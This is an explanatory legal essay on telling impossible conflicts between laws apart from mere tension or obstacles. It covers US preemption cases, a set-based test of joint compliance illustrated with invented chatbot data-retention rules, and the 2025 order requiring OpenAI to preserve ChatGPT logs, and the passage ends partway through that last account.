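# When AI Systems Face Conflicting Laws: Telling Impossibility from Tension

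## Impossibility and obstacle preemption in United States law

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence systems answer to national governments, individual states, courts and regulators. Sometimes a company says it cannot comply with two of them at once. In May 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted. News publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI objected that privacy laws require it to delete such data when a user asks.

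A complaint like this can mean that the company cannot satisfy both laws. It can also mean that the company could satisfy both, but only at a price it would rather not pay or in a way that defeats the purpose of one of them. People call all of these situations "conflict", but American courts have had to use the word more carefully because, under the US Constitution, a state law that conflicts with a federal law has no effect. Judges call it impossibility when no action open to a person satisfies both duties, and an obstacle when the person can meet both but obeying the state law frustrates the purpose of the federal one. A duty that only makes the other more expensive to meet creates a tension, which is neither impossibility nor an obstacle, so both laws remain in effect.

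### Federal supremacy

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law the "supreme Law of the Land". It follows that a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Preemption mostly arises as a defence. When someone sues a company under state law, the company may argue that federal law preempts the claim, and it then has to prove this.

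Congress can displace state law explicitly, which lawyers call express preemption. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* describes the latest ruling on that clause, *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, which the Supreme Court decided seven to two in June 2026. The clause defeats a claim that a pesticide needed a cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered the product and approved its label without one. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Court treated the agency's decision as itself a federal labelling requirement, so a state verdict demanding the warning would add another. The dispute under an express clause is about what its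 words cover, and the company need not show that it could not have obeyed both laws.

Many federal statutes contain no such clause, so judges must decide whether Congress displaced state law by implication. Field preemption means that Congress has taken over a whole subject and left no room for state rules, even harmless ones. The Supreme Court found field preemption in a tobacco inspection statute in which Congress had declared uniform national standards "imperative". Conflict preemption applies when Congress left room for state law but a particular state rule conflicts with a federal one. Its two branches are impossibility and obstacle preemption.

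Judges traditionally start from a presumption against preemption. In areas that states have long regulated, such as health and safety, judges assume that Congress did not displace state law unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The presumption has weakened. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to express preemption clauses, and several justices have doubted it more broadly.

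### Seven percent and eight percent

The standard illustration of impossibility comes from the Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). California barred the sale of avocados containing less than 8% oil by weight. The state used oil content to measure maturity because an avocado picked too early looks much like a good one but later shrivels or turns rubbery. Federal marketing orders for South Florida used picking dates, sizes and weights instead, so some Florida avocados met the federal standard but not California's. The growers sued, arguing that the federal standard should displace the state one.

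They lost that argument. The Supreme Court held that two standards do not conflict merely because they differ. Justice Brennan said they would conflict if federal orders forbade the marketing of any avocado testing above 7% oil while California excluded any avocado below 8%. No avocado could meet both rules, so the state rule would have to fall, and a court would not need to ask what Congress intended. The actual federal rules set an earliest picking date, and the trial court had indicated that growers might have avoided the rejections by leaving the fruit on the trees longer. Doing so would have been joint compliance, meaning conduct that satisfies every applicable duty at once. Waiting would presumably have cost the growers some early sales, but that cost did not make joint compliance impossible.

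The case came close to raising a harder question, which is whether a way of complying still counts if it ruins the product. West Indian varieties, about 12% of the Florida crop, did not reach 8% oil until they were past their prime, so their growers could have obeyed both laws only by shipping fruit that few people wanted. The Court did not have to decide the question because these varieties travelled and kept so badly that selling them in California was unprofitable with or without the oil rule. A similar question arose fifty years later in a case about a painkiller.

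After ruling out impossibility, the Court considered whether Congress meant to displace the state rule, and found little sign that it did. The federal statute used the phrase "minimum standards", and a committee of South Florida growers and handlers drafted the maturity rules each year for the Secretary of Agriculture, who had apparently adopted every one. Brennan reasoned that it would be odd for Congress to have let growers in one region strip other states of their power to protect consumers.

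### Laws that one can obey and still frustrate

The Court stated the older obstacle test in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), holding that a state law must give way if it stands as an obstacle to "the full purposes and objectives of Congress". Pennsylvania required adult non-citizens to register with the state every year, carry a state card and show it to the police on demand. Congress then set up a single federal registration and imposed no general duty to carry a card. A non-citizen could have obeyed both laws by registering twice and carrying the state card, but the Court struck down the Pennsylvania law because Congress had chosen one national system that would protect law-abiding non-citizens from that sort of policing.

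*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) has the same structure. Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Soon afterwards, Congress passed milder sanctions, which the President could tighten or lift as the Burmese government's conduct changed. A company could comply with both laws by staying out of Burma. But the President could not offer Burma relief from a boycott that Massachusetts controlled, and the Court found that the state law weakened the bargaining position Congress had given him.

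In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), Alexis Geier, who was injured in a 1987 Honda with no airbag, argued that local tort law had required one. Federal rules required carmakers to fit some of their 1987 cars with passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic belts, and let them choose the device. Honda could have put an airbag in every car without breaking any federal rule. The Court still held, five to four, that federal law preempted the claim, because a jury verdict for Geier would have obstructed the Department of Transportation's deliberate policy of introducing passive restraints gradually and with a mix of devices.

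When federal law permits what state law forbids, obeying both is possible, but the state law may still be preempted. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), a federal statute allowed national banks in small towns to sell insurance, and a Florida law stopped most of them from doing so. The bank could obey both by selling no insurance. Justice Breyer, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that this was not impossibility, though it would have been if federal law had ordered the bank to sell. The Court still ruled against Florida because Congress had meant to grant a power that individual states could not cancel. The result depends on how a court reads the federal permission. Federal approval of Florida's avocados, by contrast, gave the growers no comparable right to sell them in California.

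One law often permits what another prohibits. An AI company in that position can always obey both by following the stricter one, so it has no impossibility argument, though it may have an obstacle argument.

### What a company can do by itself

The avocado growers could comply on their own by waiting a few weeks. Compliance is harder to judge when it depends on a regulator, a problem the Supreme Court addressed in a series of cases about warnings on medicines.

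In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, had lost a forearm after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and a jury found the warning label inadequate. Wyeth argued that it could not change a label that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. But an FDA regulation let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning immediately if it applied for approval at the same time. Wyeth could have changed the label without waiting for the FDA, so the Court found no impossibility. Because the FDA might later have reversed the change, the Court said a maker could still win with "clear evidence" that the agency would have refused the warning, but Wyeth had no such evidence.

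Generic drugs follow different rules, which is why the Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) came out the other way. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. State law in Minnesota and Louisiana required a safer label. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match that of the brand-name original. The two women proposed several ways out:

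- The companies could have used the same quick-change procedure as Wyeth. The FDA replied that a generic maker may use it only to match a new brand-name label or to follow the agency's instructions.
- They could have written to doctors with a stronger warning. The FDA counted such letters as labelling, so they had to be consistent with the approved label too.
- They could have asked the FDA to get the brand-name label changed, after which the generic label would have followed. The FDA agreed that this route existed and thought the companies had a duty to take it.

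The deciding issue was whether the company could have complied with both laws by asking the FDA for help. Justice Thomas, writing for a five-justice majority, compared that process to a game of Mouse Trap, because the FDA would have had to find the evidence sufficient, negotiate with the brand-name maker and complete the label change. He wrote that the question is whether the company could "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it", and concluded that it could not. Asking for help would not have satisfied state law either, since state law required a better label, not communication with the FDA. The Supreme Court reasoned that if hypothetical help counted, few conflicts would be real, because a company could always have persuaded the agency to issue new regulations or Congress to pass a new statute.

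Justice Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, answered well that asking for a change in the law is different from using a procedure the law already provides. She would have let a generic maker prove impossibility by showing that the FDA had refused its request, had not answered by the time of the injury, or had already considered the evidence and left the warnings unchanged. Justice Thomas objected that companies would always have to prove what an agency would have done. But most of these showings are matters of record, and a company that asked promptly would have that record. In practice, her rule would have made companies ask the FDA before claiming impossibility.

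The majority admitted that its rule produced an awkward result. A patient injured by the brand-name drug could sue over its label, but a patient whose pharmacist had substituted the generic could not, and generics made up 75% of prescriptions. Thomas left that for Congress and the FDA to fix. The holding is narrower than the word "independently" suggests. It covers a company that needs the federal government's "special permission and assistance", when an agency must use judgment in deciding whether to give it. It does not cover a company that only needs an official to stamp a form.

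The idea that a company should have asked its regulator persists. FindLaw reports that in the Roundup litigation, the Missouri Court of Appeals saw no irreconcilable conflict because Monsanto could have argued to the EPA for a new warning. The Supreme Court then decided for Monsanto on the express preemption clause.

A company that does ask the regulator and is refused must still prove what the regulator refused. *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug that some patients blamed for broken thigh bones. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures", and the FDA had rejected the text. The patients argued that the agency had objected to the wording and would have accepted an accurate warning about the more serious fractures they had suffered. The Court explained that "clear evidence" requires the maker to show that it fully informed the FDA of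 the reasons for the warning that state law demanded, and that the FDA then told the maker it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the maker has shown this. The refusal must also come through an action that carries the force of law, such as a regulation or a formal rejection, so an official's informal remark that a warning seems unnecessary is not enough.

### Whether a company can always stop selling

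Any company facing two conflicting rules about a product can avoid the conflict by withdrawing the product. Avoiding a conflict by not acting can be called exit. If exit counts as compliance, it is rarely impossible to comply with both rules.

The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013). Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and suffered a reaction that destroyed skin or opened wounds across 60 to 65% of her body's surface and left her nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug's design unreasonably dangerous and awarded her over $21 million. The majority read state law as allowing a manufacturer to meet its duty by either changing the drug's design or strengthening its warning. Mutual could not redesign sulindac, because federal law required the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug and because the drug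 is a single molecule. Federal law also barred Mutual, as a generic manufacturer, from changing the label on its own. The federal appeals court had reasoned that Mutual could have complied with both state and federal law by not making sulindac at all.

Justice Alito, writing for five justices, rejected the argument that a company can comply with both laws by leaving the market. He wrote that preemption cases presume that a person trying to obey both laws does not have to "cease acting altogether". He pointed out that the company could have left the market in every case where the Court had found impossibility. Even the 7% and 8% avocado rules would be compatible under that argument, since a grower could sell nothing in California. Alito set aside the rare case in which a law directly requires a company to pull a product.

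Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, took impossibility literally and reasoned that Mutual could comply with both state and federal law by leaving New Hampshire or paying damages. A state law that drives a useful drug off the market might still be an obstacle to federal aims, but someone has to show that it harms those aims, and Breyer saw no convincing evidence of that for sulindac.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, disputed an earlier step. In her view, New Hampshire had never ordered Mutual to change the label. It had made the company pay for injuries from an unreasonably dangerous drug, and even a better warning might not have spared it. Mutual could withdraw the drug or keep selling it and pay compensation as a cost of business, so she argued that the state had given it an incentive rather than a command. Alito replied that a statute backed by a fine offers the same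 choice between leaving the market and paying. She answered that a company paying a fine has broken the law, but one paying this kind of compensation need not have disobeyed any order to change its label. She added that FDA approval had never included a right to go on selling free of liability, and that makers regularly withdraw approved drugs when new risks appear.

The majority has the better argument that leaving the market should not count as a way to comply with both laws. Most business regulation is conditional, such as a rule that anyone who sells a product must label it a certain way. Someone who sells nothing satisfies every such rule, including rules that contradict each other, so if leaving the market counted, it would never be impossible to comply with them all. Breyer accepts that consequence and relies on the obstacle test instead. Sotomayor's point about incentives holds whether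 or not leaving counts, because one has to establish that there are two duties before asking whether they conflict.

### Purposes that nobody enacted

Relying more on the obstacle test is attractive only if the test is sound, and a number of judges and scholars think it is not. Caleb Nelson, a law professor at the University of Virginia, made the fullest case against it in *Preemption* (2000). He argues that statutes are compromises in which Congress pursues an aim only as far as it has the votes. A judge who strikes down a state law for hindering the "full" purpose of a federal statute may therefore give one side something it failed to win in Congress. Nelson would instead ask whether state law contradicts a rule that federal law actually contains. This test is broader than impossibility, because a federal right to sell insurance contradicts a state ban on selling it even though a bank can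 obey both by not selling insurance.

Justice Thomas has taken a similar view since *Wyeth*, where he rejected preemption based on purposes that the text does not embody. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court rejected a mining company's argument that Virginia's ban on uranium mining frustrated federal nuclear policy. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that judges should not look for unenacted federal purposes. Three other justices agreed with the result but did not join that reasoning, so it is not binding precedent.

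*Geier* is probably the critics' strongest example. The Court drew the purpose that defeated the airbag claim largely from a regulator's account of its own rule, and it gave that account some weight. But regulators can change their positions. Breyer gave the FDA's view no special weight in his Supreme Court dissent in the sulindac case, noting that the agency had once found no preemption of drug suits, then argued for it, then against it, and then for it again, and had set out its latest positions only in litigation briefs.

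Defenders of the obstacle test answer that Congress cannot foresee every state law that might undo a federal programme. Without the test, Massachusetts could have run its own Burma policy alongside the President's. Sotomayor conceded that judges can abuse the test by defining a federal purpose too broadly, but she thought it made them ask the right question, which is whether FDA approval is a ceiling on safety that stricter state law would undermine or a floor that state law may build on. The Court decided *Bartlett* on impossibility without addressing that question.

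How broadly a judge reads one branch affects the other. Thomas warned in the metoclopramide case that a narrow view of impossibility would leave the Supremacy Clause with little force. The dissenters disagreed because the obstacle test would remain, and they noted that Thomas did not believe in that test. In a part of the opinion that only four justices supported, Thomas relied on Nelson's article to argue that the words "to the Contrary notwithstanding" in the Supremacy Clause mean that courts should not strain to reconcile state law with federal law. That reading leaves little of the presumption against preemption. Nelson's article would therefore make other conflicts easier to find, even though it would also narrow the obstacle test.

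Courts have recently been cautious about letting broad federal interests displace state law. In the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), a soldier sued a military contractor under state law for negligent supervision after one of its workers, a suicide bomber, disabled him at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* explains that the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government does not displace every such claim from a war zone. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al* adds that the law protects contractors only where the government directed the very conduct at issue, and Fluor's conduct had gone against military instructions. Justice Thomas wrote for six justices, including Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson.

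### Where no law is supreme

Preemption doctrine identifies a conflict between laws and determines which one yields. The impossibility test can identify conflicts anywhere, because whether any avocado has at most 7% oil and at least 8% does not depend on who made the rules. Only the Supremacy Clause determines which law yields. California's rule would have fallen because the Constitution ranks it below the federal one, regardless of the merits of measuring oil.

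The obstacle test depends even more heavily on that ranking. It protects federal purposes from state law but not the reverse, so no court asks whether a federal marketing order frustrates California's aims. Without the ranking, each law may be an obstacle to the other, and the test provides no way to decide whose purpose matters more. Two American states have no such ranking between them, and neither do two countries. OpenAI could ask the question Brennan asked about the avocados, whether any conduct would satisfy both laws, of its New York order and a foreign deletion law. If the answer were no, American preemption law would provide no basis for choosing which one to break.

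## How to test whether two legal duties can both be met

Brennan's question about the avocados works for any pair of laws once one lists what the duty-bearer, the person or company on whom the duties fall, could do. Let A be the set of actions open to the duty-bearer. Let C1 be the actions in A that satisfy one law, and C2 the actions in A that satisfy the other. Neither C1 nor C2 may be empty, because a law that the duty-bearer could not obey even on its own is a separate problem. Joint compliance means choosing an action that belongs to both C1 and C2. The comparison can turn up three kinds of trouble:

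- Impossibility: C1 and C2 share no member (in symbols, C1 ∩ C2 = ∅).
- Tension: C1 and C2 share a member, but the cheapest shared action costs too much in a specific sense. Take the cheapest way to obey each law alone. The shared action costs more than the dearer of those two.
- Obstacle: a shared action satisfies both laws but defeats the purpose of one of them.

The definition of tension uses the dearer of the two separate costs because no shared action can cost less. If obeying one law costs at least $50,000 and obeying the other costs at least $10,000, an action that obeys both must cost at least $50,000. Anything the duty-bearer pays above that is the price of having to obey both laws at once:

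extra cost = cheapest cost in C1 ∩ C2 − the larger of (cheapest cost in C1, cheapest cost in C2)

An obstacle can arise whether or not obeying both laws adds a burden. If only some of the actions that comply with both laws defeat the purpose of one, the duty-bearer can choose a different action. The national bank in Florida had no such choice, because it could obey both laws only by selling no insurance, which defeated the purpose of one of them.

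### Keeping and deleting the same transcript

An invented company runs a chatbot under two invented laws. A retention law requires it to keep each transcript for at least 180 days so that investigators can read it. A deletion law requires it to delete each transcript by day 365 to protect users' privacy. The company can obey both laws by deleting each transcript on any day from 180 to 365. If the deletion law instead set the limit at day 30, no deletion day would satisfy both.

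Suppose the company has three ways of handling its transcripts, with invented yearly costs:

| Action | Cost | Keeps for 180 days | Deletes by day 365 | Deletes by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write everything to a permanent archive | $50,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Delete every transcript on day 1 | $10,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use an erasable store and delete on day 200 | $120,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

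Under the 365-day limit, only the erasable store satisfies both laws. It costs $120,000 a year, while complying with only the more expensive of the two laws would cost $50,000, so the company faces a tension of $70,000 a year. If the store cost $10 million, the company might well say that it could not comply, but it would still face a tension. Under the 30-day limit, the company has no extra cost to calculate, because no spending can make a transcript both exist and not exist on day 100.

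As a fourth option for the 30-day variant, an engineer might propose encrypting each transcript, destroying the key on day 30 and keeping the encrypted file until day 180. If the deletion law treats destroying the key as deletion, and the retention law requires only that the company keep "the file", this satisfies the wording of both. But investigators would receive a file that nobody can read. Complying with both laws would no longer be impossible, but it would defeat the purpose of the retention law, which makes the conflict an obstacle.

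Segmentation, which means applying different rules to different users, places or data, can also change the result. Suppose the company holds 1,000 transcripts. Only the retention law covers 600 of them, only the 30-day deletion law covers 350, and both laws cover the remaining 50. The company cannot comply if it uses one deletion date for everything, but if it sorts the transcripts, it can keep the 600, delete the 350 and face an impossibility only for the 50. It might shrink that group further by splitting the transcripts themselves. If the deletion law protects only names and contact details, and investigators do not need those, the company can remove them by day 30 and keep the rest.

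### Commands, prohibitions and permissions

Whether two laws can conflict depends partly on what kind of rule each one is. The examples in this table are also invented.

| Pair | Example | Can the duty-bearer satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|
| Two commands | Keep transcripts for 180 days; send users a yearly report | Yes, unless doing one rules out the other |
| A command and a prohibition | Keep this transcript until day 180; do not hold it after day 30 | No, if both cover the same act by the same company at the same time |
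| Two prohibitions | Do not sell user data; do not show advertisements | Yes, by doing neither, unless abstaining is itself forbidden |
| A permission and a prohibition | You may hold transcripts for a year; do not hold them after day 30 | Yes, by not using the permission, though this may be an obstacle |

Two legal duties are most clearly impossible to meet together when one requires an act and the other forbids it. Hill (1987), in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, cites an English case of 1840 in which one authority ordered a sheriff to hand the proceeds of a sale to a creditor and another ordered him not to. Hill adds that such clear cases are rare.

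Two commands usually conflict because of the facts. Hill's example is a Liverpool bus driver who had a duty to drive carefully and to keep to his timetable. If traffic and roadworks make it unsafe to finish a 15-mile route in 75 minutes, and the timetable allows 70, the driver cannot do both. He could do both on an empty road, so reading the two rules alone would not reveal the conflict.

Two prohibitions are the easiest pair of duties to satisfy because the duty-bearer can comply by avoiding both forbidden acts. A chatbot can nearly always do this by refusing a request. If one law forbids it to recommend medicines by brand name and another by chemical name, it can decline to recommend any. The refusal may serve the user badly and may defeat a law's purpose, but it breaks neither prohibition. Refusing doesn't work when a law requires an answer, such as a rule that a poison helpline must name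 the antidote. It also doesn't help with duties about data, since declining to discuss a transcript doesn't delete it.

Some rules worded as prohibitions in effect require action. "Do not delete before day 180" and "do not hold after day 30" are examples, because a company that has a transcript must either hold it or delete it. The company can abstain from both only by never recording the conversation. Similarly, a seller can comply with both the 7% and 8% avocado rules by quitting the market, so the rules count as an impossibility only if A leaves out that option.

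A permission can never produce an impossibility, because every action in A is consistent with it. Munzer, in *Validity and Legal Conflicts* (1973), imagines one rule that forbids doctors to treat people they find injured on the road and another that permits it. A doctor who drives on obeys both rules. Munzer thinks the rules can clash even for that doctor, if professional ethics and a public policy of reducing road deaths strongly favor helping. Under the definitions used here, that clash is an obstacle, because the doctor can obey both rules only by defeating the policy behind the permission.

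Munzer also requires the permission to be explicit. If a country with no law on alcohol later bans its sale, nobody would say the ban conflicts with the earlier silence. Likewise, a developer whose home country has no rule on some practice cannot treat that silence as a law that conflicts with a foreign ban.

### What changes the answer

Many claims of conflict describe the duties too broadly to test. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a paper on how companies manage the credentials that AI agents use, reports "irreconcilable conflicts" among European, American and Chinese rules. But a company can sometimes satisfy two sets of rules that differ widely, as with the avocado standards. To establish an impossibility, one must name a company, an act and two provisions, then check that no action satisfies both provisions. The paper also offers companies a way to manage these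 conflicts. If a company can do so while obeying every law involved, the conflict is a tension rather than an impossibility.

In Munzer's account, a full statement of a rule gives the person bound, the act, the circumstances, and whether the person must do the act or refrain from it. A difference in any of these can make it possible to comply with both laws. Suppose the retention law binds the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to users, while the deletion law binds the developer that built the model. The deployer can keep its copy of a transcript while the developer deletes its own. The laws would conflict only if they bound the same company, or if the deployer's only copy were the one on the developer's servers.

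The choice of duty-bearer matters even more when people ask what a model should do. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems do not currently have legal duties, so the duties fall on companies and people. A model answering a user can choose only what to reply, while the company that develops it can also change how the company stores data, sort users by country or apply for a licence. There may therefore be no reply that satisfies both laws even though the company could comply with both.

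Whether segmentation can work depends on what determines where each law applies. Kolt and colleagues note that an AI system might be governed by the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects live. They suggest that a system could work out the applicable law from location data, information about the user, or contracts. If both laws apply based on the user's location, a company can treat users in different countries differently. If one law applies based on the user's location and the other based on the developer's, both may cover the same conversation, and sorting users will not keep the two laws apart.

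Duties that bind on different days can both be met in sequence, as when the company keeps a transcript until day 180 and then deletes it. But a company's earlier choices also limit its later options. One that put everything in a permanent archive may truthfully say on day 365 that it cannot delete a transcript. It seems fairer to draw up A as of the time when the company knew, or should have known, about both duties. Otherwise, it could create an impossibility by building its product badly. A product's current behavior is also a poor guide to what is technically feasible, since its engineers may be able to change it.

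An authorisation (a licence, waiver or exemption) adds actions to C1 or C2 by permitting what a law would otherwise forbid. If the privacy regulator has exempted transcripts that investigators need, the company can keep those until day 180. It is harder to say whether to count an exemption that the regulator might grant, and the justices divided over a similar question in the metoclopramide case.

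A company can also withdraw only part of a service. A chatbot that declines one question is still on sale and answering others, so someone who agrees with the majority in the sulindac case that leaving the market is not compliance could still reasonably keep refusal in A.

### When the two laws come from different countries

American judges have used a joint-compliance test in cross-border cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), American states accused London reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurance companies, of conspiring to restrict the liability cover available in the United States. The states said the scheme had made pollution cover almost unobtainable for most buyers in California. With the British government's support, the reinsurers answered that Parliament comprehensively regulated their market and that their conduct was lawful under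 that system. They asked the American courts to hold back out of international comity, the respect that countries owe one another's laws.

Justice Souter, writing for five justices, found no conflict. He relied on a restatement of foreign relations law, which is an influential summary by American legal scholars. Under it, no conflict exists when a person "can comply with the laws of both" states. The reinsurers did not argue that British law required them to do anything American law prohibited. They could have obeyed both laws by not making the alleged agreements. In the table's terms, they had at most a permission under British law and a prohibition under American law.

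Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, called this proposition "breathtakingly broad". Conflict-of-laws lawyers ordinarily say "conflict" when two countries' rules would decide a dispute differently, even if a person could obey both. Scalia also thought Souter had misread the restatement, whose joint-compliance passage applies only after a court has found it reasonable for both countries to regulate the conduct. He thought it plainly unreasonable for the United States to do so here, since the conduct took place mainly in Britain, the defendants were British, and Congress had left most insurance regulation to the states.

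Scalia was right to ask first whether each law applies, because a law that does not apply to someone imposes no duty that could conflict with another. But his argument does not show that the reinsurers could not obey both laws, and he did not claim that it did. The justices disagreed mainly about how far American law should reach when a foreign company could obey it without breaking its own country's law.

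Scalia later dropped the kind of balancing he used to decide that question, and so did the restatement's next edition in 2018. A former Supreme Court clerk who worked on the case points out in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2023) that Scalia quoted the parts of the restatement's factors that favoured Britain and left out parts that favoured the United States, including effects on American territory.

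The same retrospective describes a case in which a federal appeals court dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese vitamin makers because, in the court's view, Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices. The former clerk thinks the dismissal was a mistake. On his reading, American courts may excuse conduct that foreign law compels only if the company was likely to suffer severe sanctions for disobeying and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. Under that rule, showing that C1 and C2 share no member would not be enough to excuse a company.

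### Narrow and wide definitions in international law

International lawyers have debated the same choice for decades, mostly in relation to treaties that bind the same country. Yip (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, collects the main definitions. In 1953, Wilfred Jenks recognised a direct incompatibility only where a party to two treaties cannot comply with both at once. In 2003, Joost Pauwelyn used the term "necessary conflicts" for cases where obeying one rule always breaks the other, but he also analysed pairs in which one rule permits what another prohibits, or exempts a country from what another commands. According to Yip, most writers now favour a definition that includes those pairs.

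The best argument for the wider definition is that the narrow one lets a prohibition override a permission by default. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, considers an environmental treaty that permits countries to restrict trade and a trade treaty that prohibits it. On the narrow definition there is no conflict, because a country can obey both by not restricting trade. Lawyers then have no reason to apply their usual tie-breakers, under which the later or more specific rule prevails. The prohibition prevails automatically, even if the countries that wrote the environmental treaty meant their permission to override it. Vranes instead proposes a "test of violation", taken from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, under which two rules conflict if obeying or making use of one would violate the other.

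Other writers define conflict more broadly. In a 2006 report on the growth of specialised branches of international law, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, treated two rules as conflicting when they "suggest different ways of dealing with a problem". It reasoned that strict logic leaves out the interpretation involved in any legal decision. Hill says two rules conflict when one interferes with the other's purpose, and gives obstacle preemption as an example. He also counts tax credits for saving energy and the deregulation of natural gas, since cheaper gas encourages people to burn more of it. People can easily comply with both of those policies. A legislature may want to know that they work against each other, but a company that defined conflict this broadly could complain of one between almost any two laws.

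Yip rejects both the narrow and the wide definitions because they work from the wording of rules. Yip holds that two rules conflict when people experience them as incompatible, in the sense that they should not apply together with equal force. The main evidence is a pair of rules that fits the narrow definition but that lawyers seldom call a conflict. International law forbids a country to invade and occupy another, yet requires an occupier to maintain public order, by force if necessary. The joint-compliance test can explain this example without appealing to experience. An unlawful occupier can meet both duties by withdrawing, because it then stops using force and has no occupation to police. Exit belongs in A here because the prohibition requires the occupier to leave. Companies may well feel that any expensive pair of laws is incompatible, so their experience would also be a poor guide.

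The narrow definition fits a company's claim that it cannot comply. Vranes's objection still has force, and recording obstacles separately answers it by ensuring that a permission is not overlooked just because the company could forgo it.

### Whether everything depends on the list of actions

A sceptic could say that the test only shifts the argument to what A should include, because whoever draws up A controls the result. A company can report an impossibility by leaving out the expensive engineering, and a regulator can add market exit to A and report that both duties can be met.

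The sceptic is partly right, but adding actions to A never removes one that already satisfies both laws. Someone who denies an impossibility must name an action that the company overlooked, and the company can then explain why it would not work. Some impossibilities also remain whatever is added to A, unless the addition is exit or an authorisation. For example, if both laws cover the same readable transcript, and both mean that text when they refer to keeping and deleting, no new technology will satisfy the 180-day and 30-day rules together.

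Findings about cost are less stable. If the price of the permanent archive falls from $50,000 to $20,000, the extra cost of obeying both laws rises from $70,000 to $100,000, although the company still pays $120,000 for the erasable store. A company can therefore report a growing tension while paying the same amount, so it should report the total cost beside the extra cost.

Disagreements about engineering have factual answers, though they may be hard to get. Whether to count exit or an exemption that nobody has yet granted is a judgment about what the law may fairly expect of people. The test doesn't settle this, so anyone who claims impossibility should state which choice the claim rests on. Under the 30-day limit, for instance, the chatbot company could obey both laws by recording no conversations, provided the retention law covers only existing transcripts. The company should therefore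 claim only that it cannot record conversations and still obey both laws. A court or regulator can then decide whether it is reasonable to expect the company to stop recording.

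## Keeping ChatGPT logs for a US court while European law requires deletion

For four and a half months of 2025, OpenAI was in a position similar to that of the hypothetical company with a 180-day retention law and a 30-day deletion law. It normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, and then purges it within 30 days. OpenAI continued to purge deleted conversations after *The New York Times* sued it in December 2023 over the use of its articles. The *Times* and other news publishers suspected that the deleted chats held evidence, since someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might want to erase the record.

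In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked OpenAI's lawyers whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and what legal issue explained "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". The lawyers mentioned users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations throughout the country and the world", but named no particular law in the passages Wang later quoted.

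The publishers asked again in May. In an *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and three days later she refused in a further *Order* (2025). OpenAI had by then told her that it was "taking the steps it can to comply" despite engineering difficulties, and she treated this as the answer to her January question. That answer showed that OpenAI could obey her order, but not whether it could do so without breaking another law.

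### Arguments about cost

OpenAI then took the matter to District Judge Sidney Stein. In its 3 June objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats differed from the tens of billions it still had. It added that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the extra data would be irrelevant to their claims.

OpenAI also objected to the burden of the order. American courts expect a party to preserve evidence only where the effort is proportionate to the needs of the case. OpenAI said that complying would require extensive engineering time and a sum of money that its lawyers redacted from the public version of the filing. It argued that the order would also force it to break its promises to users, who tell ChatGPT about their relationships, finances and trade secrets.

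Neither argument is a claim of impossibility. The engineering estimate described what the order would require "on its face", but OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that Wang had since limited the order to the data the company was already managing to save, so much of the estimated expense presumably no longer applied.

OpenAI's promises to users already allowed it to keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days if legal or security requirements made it do so, according to its public statement of 5 June, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Stein rejected the objection on 26 June and gave his reasons orally. He suggested that the user agreement allowed OpenAI to retain data as part of a legal process, as Belanger reported in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order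 To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he also thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

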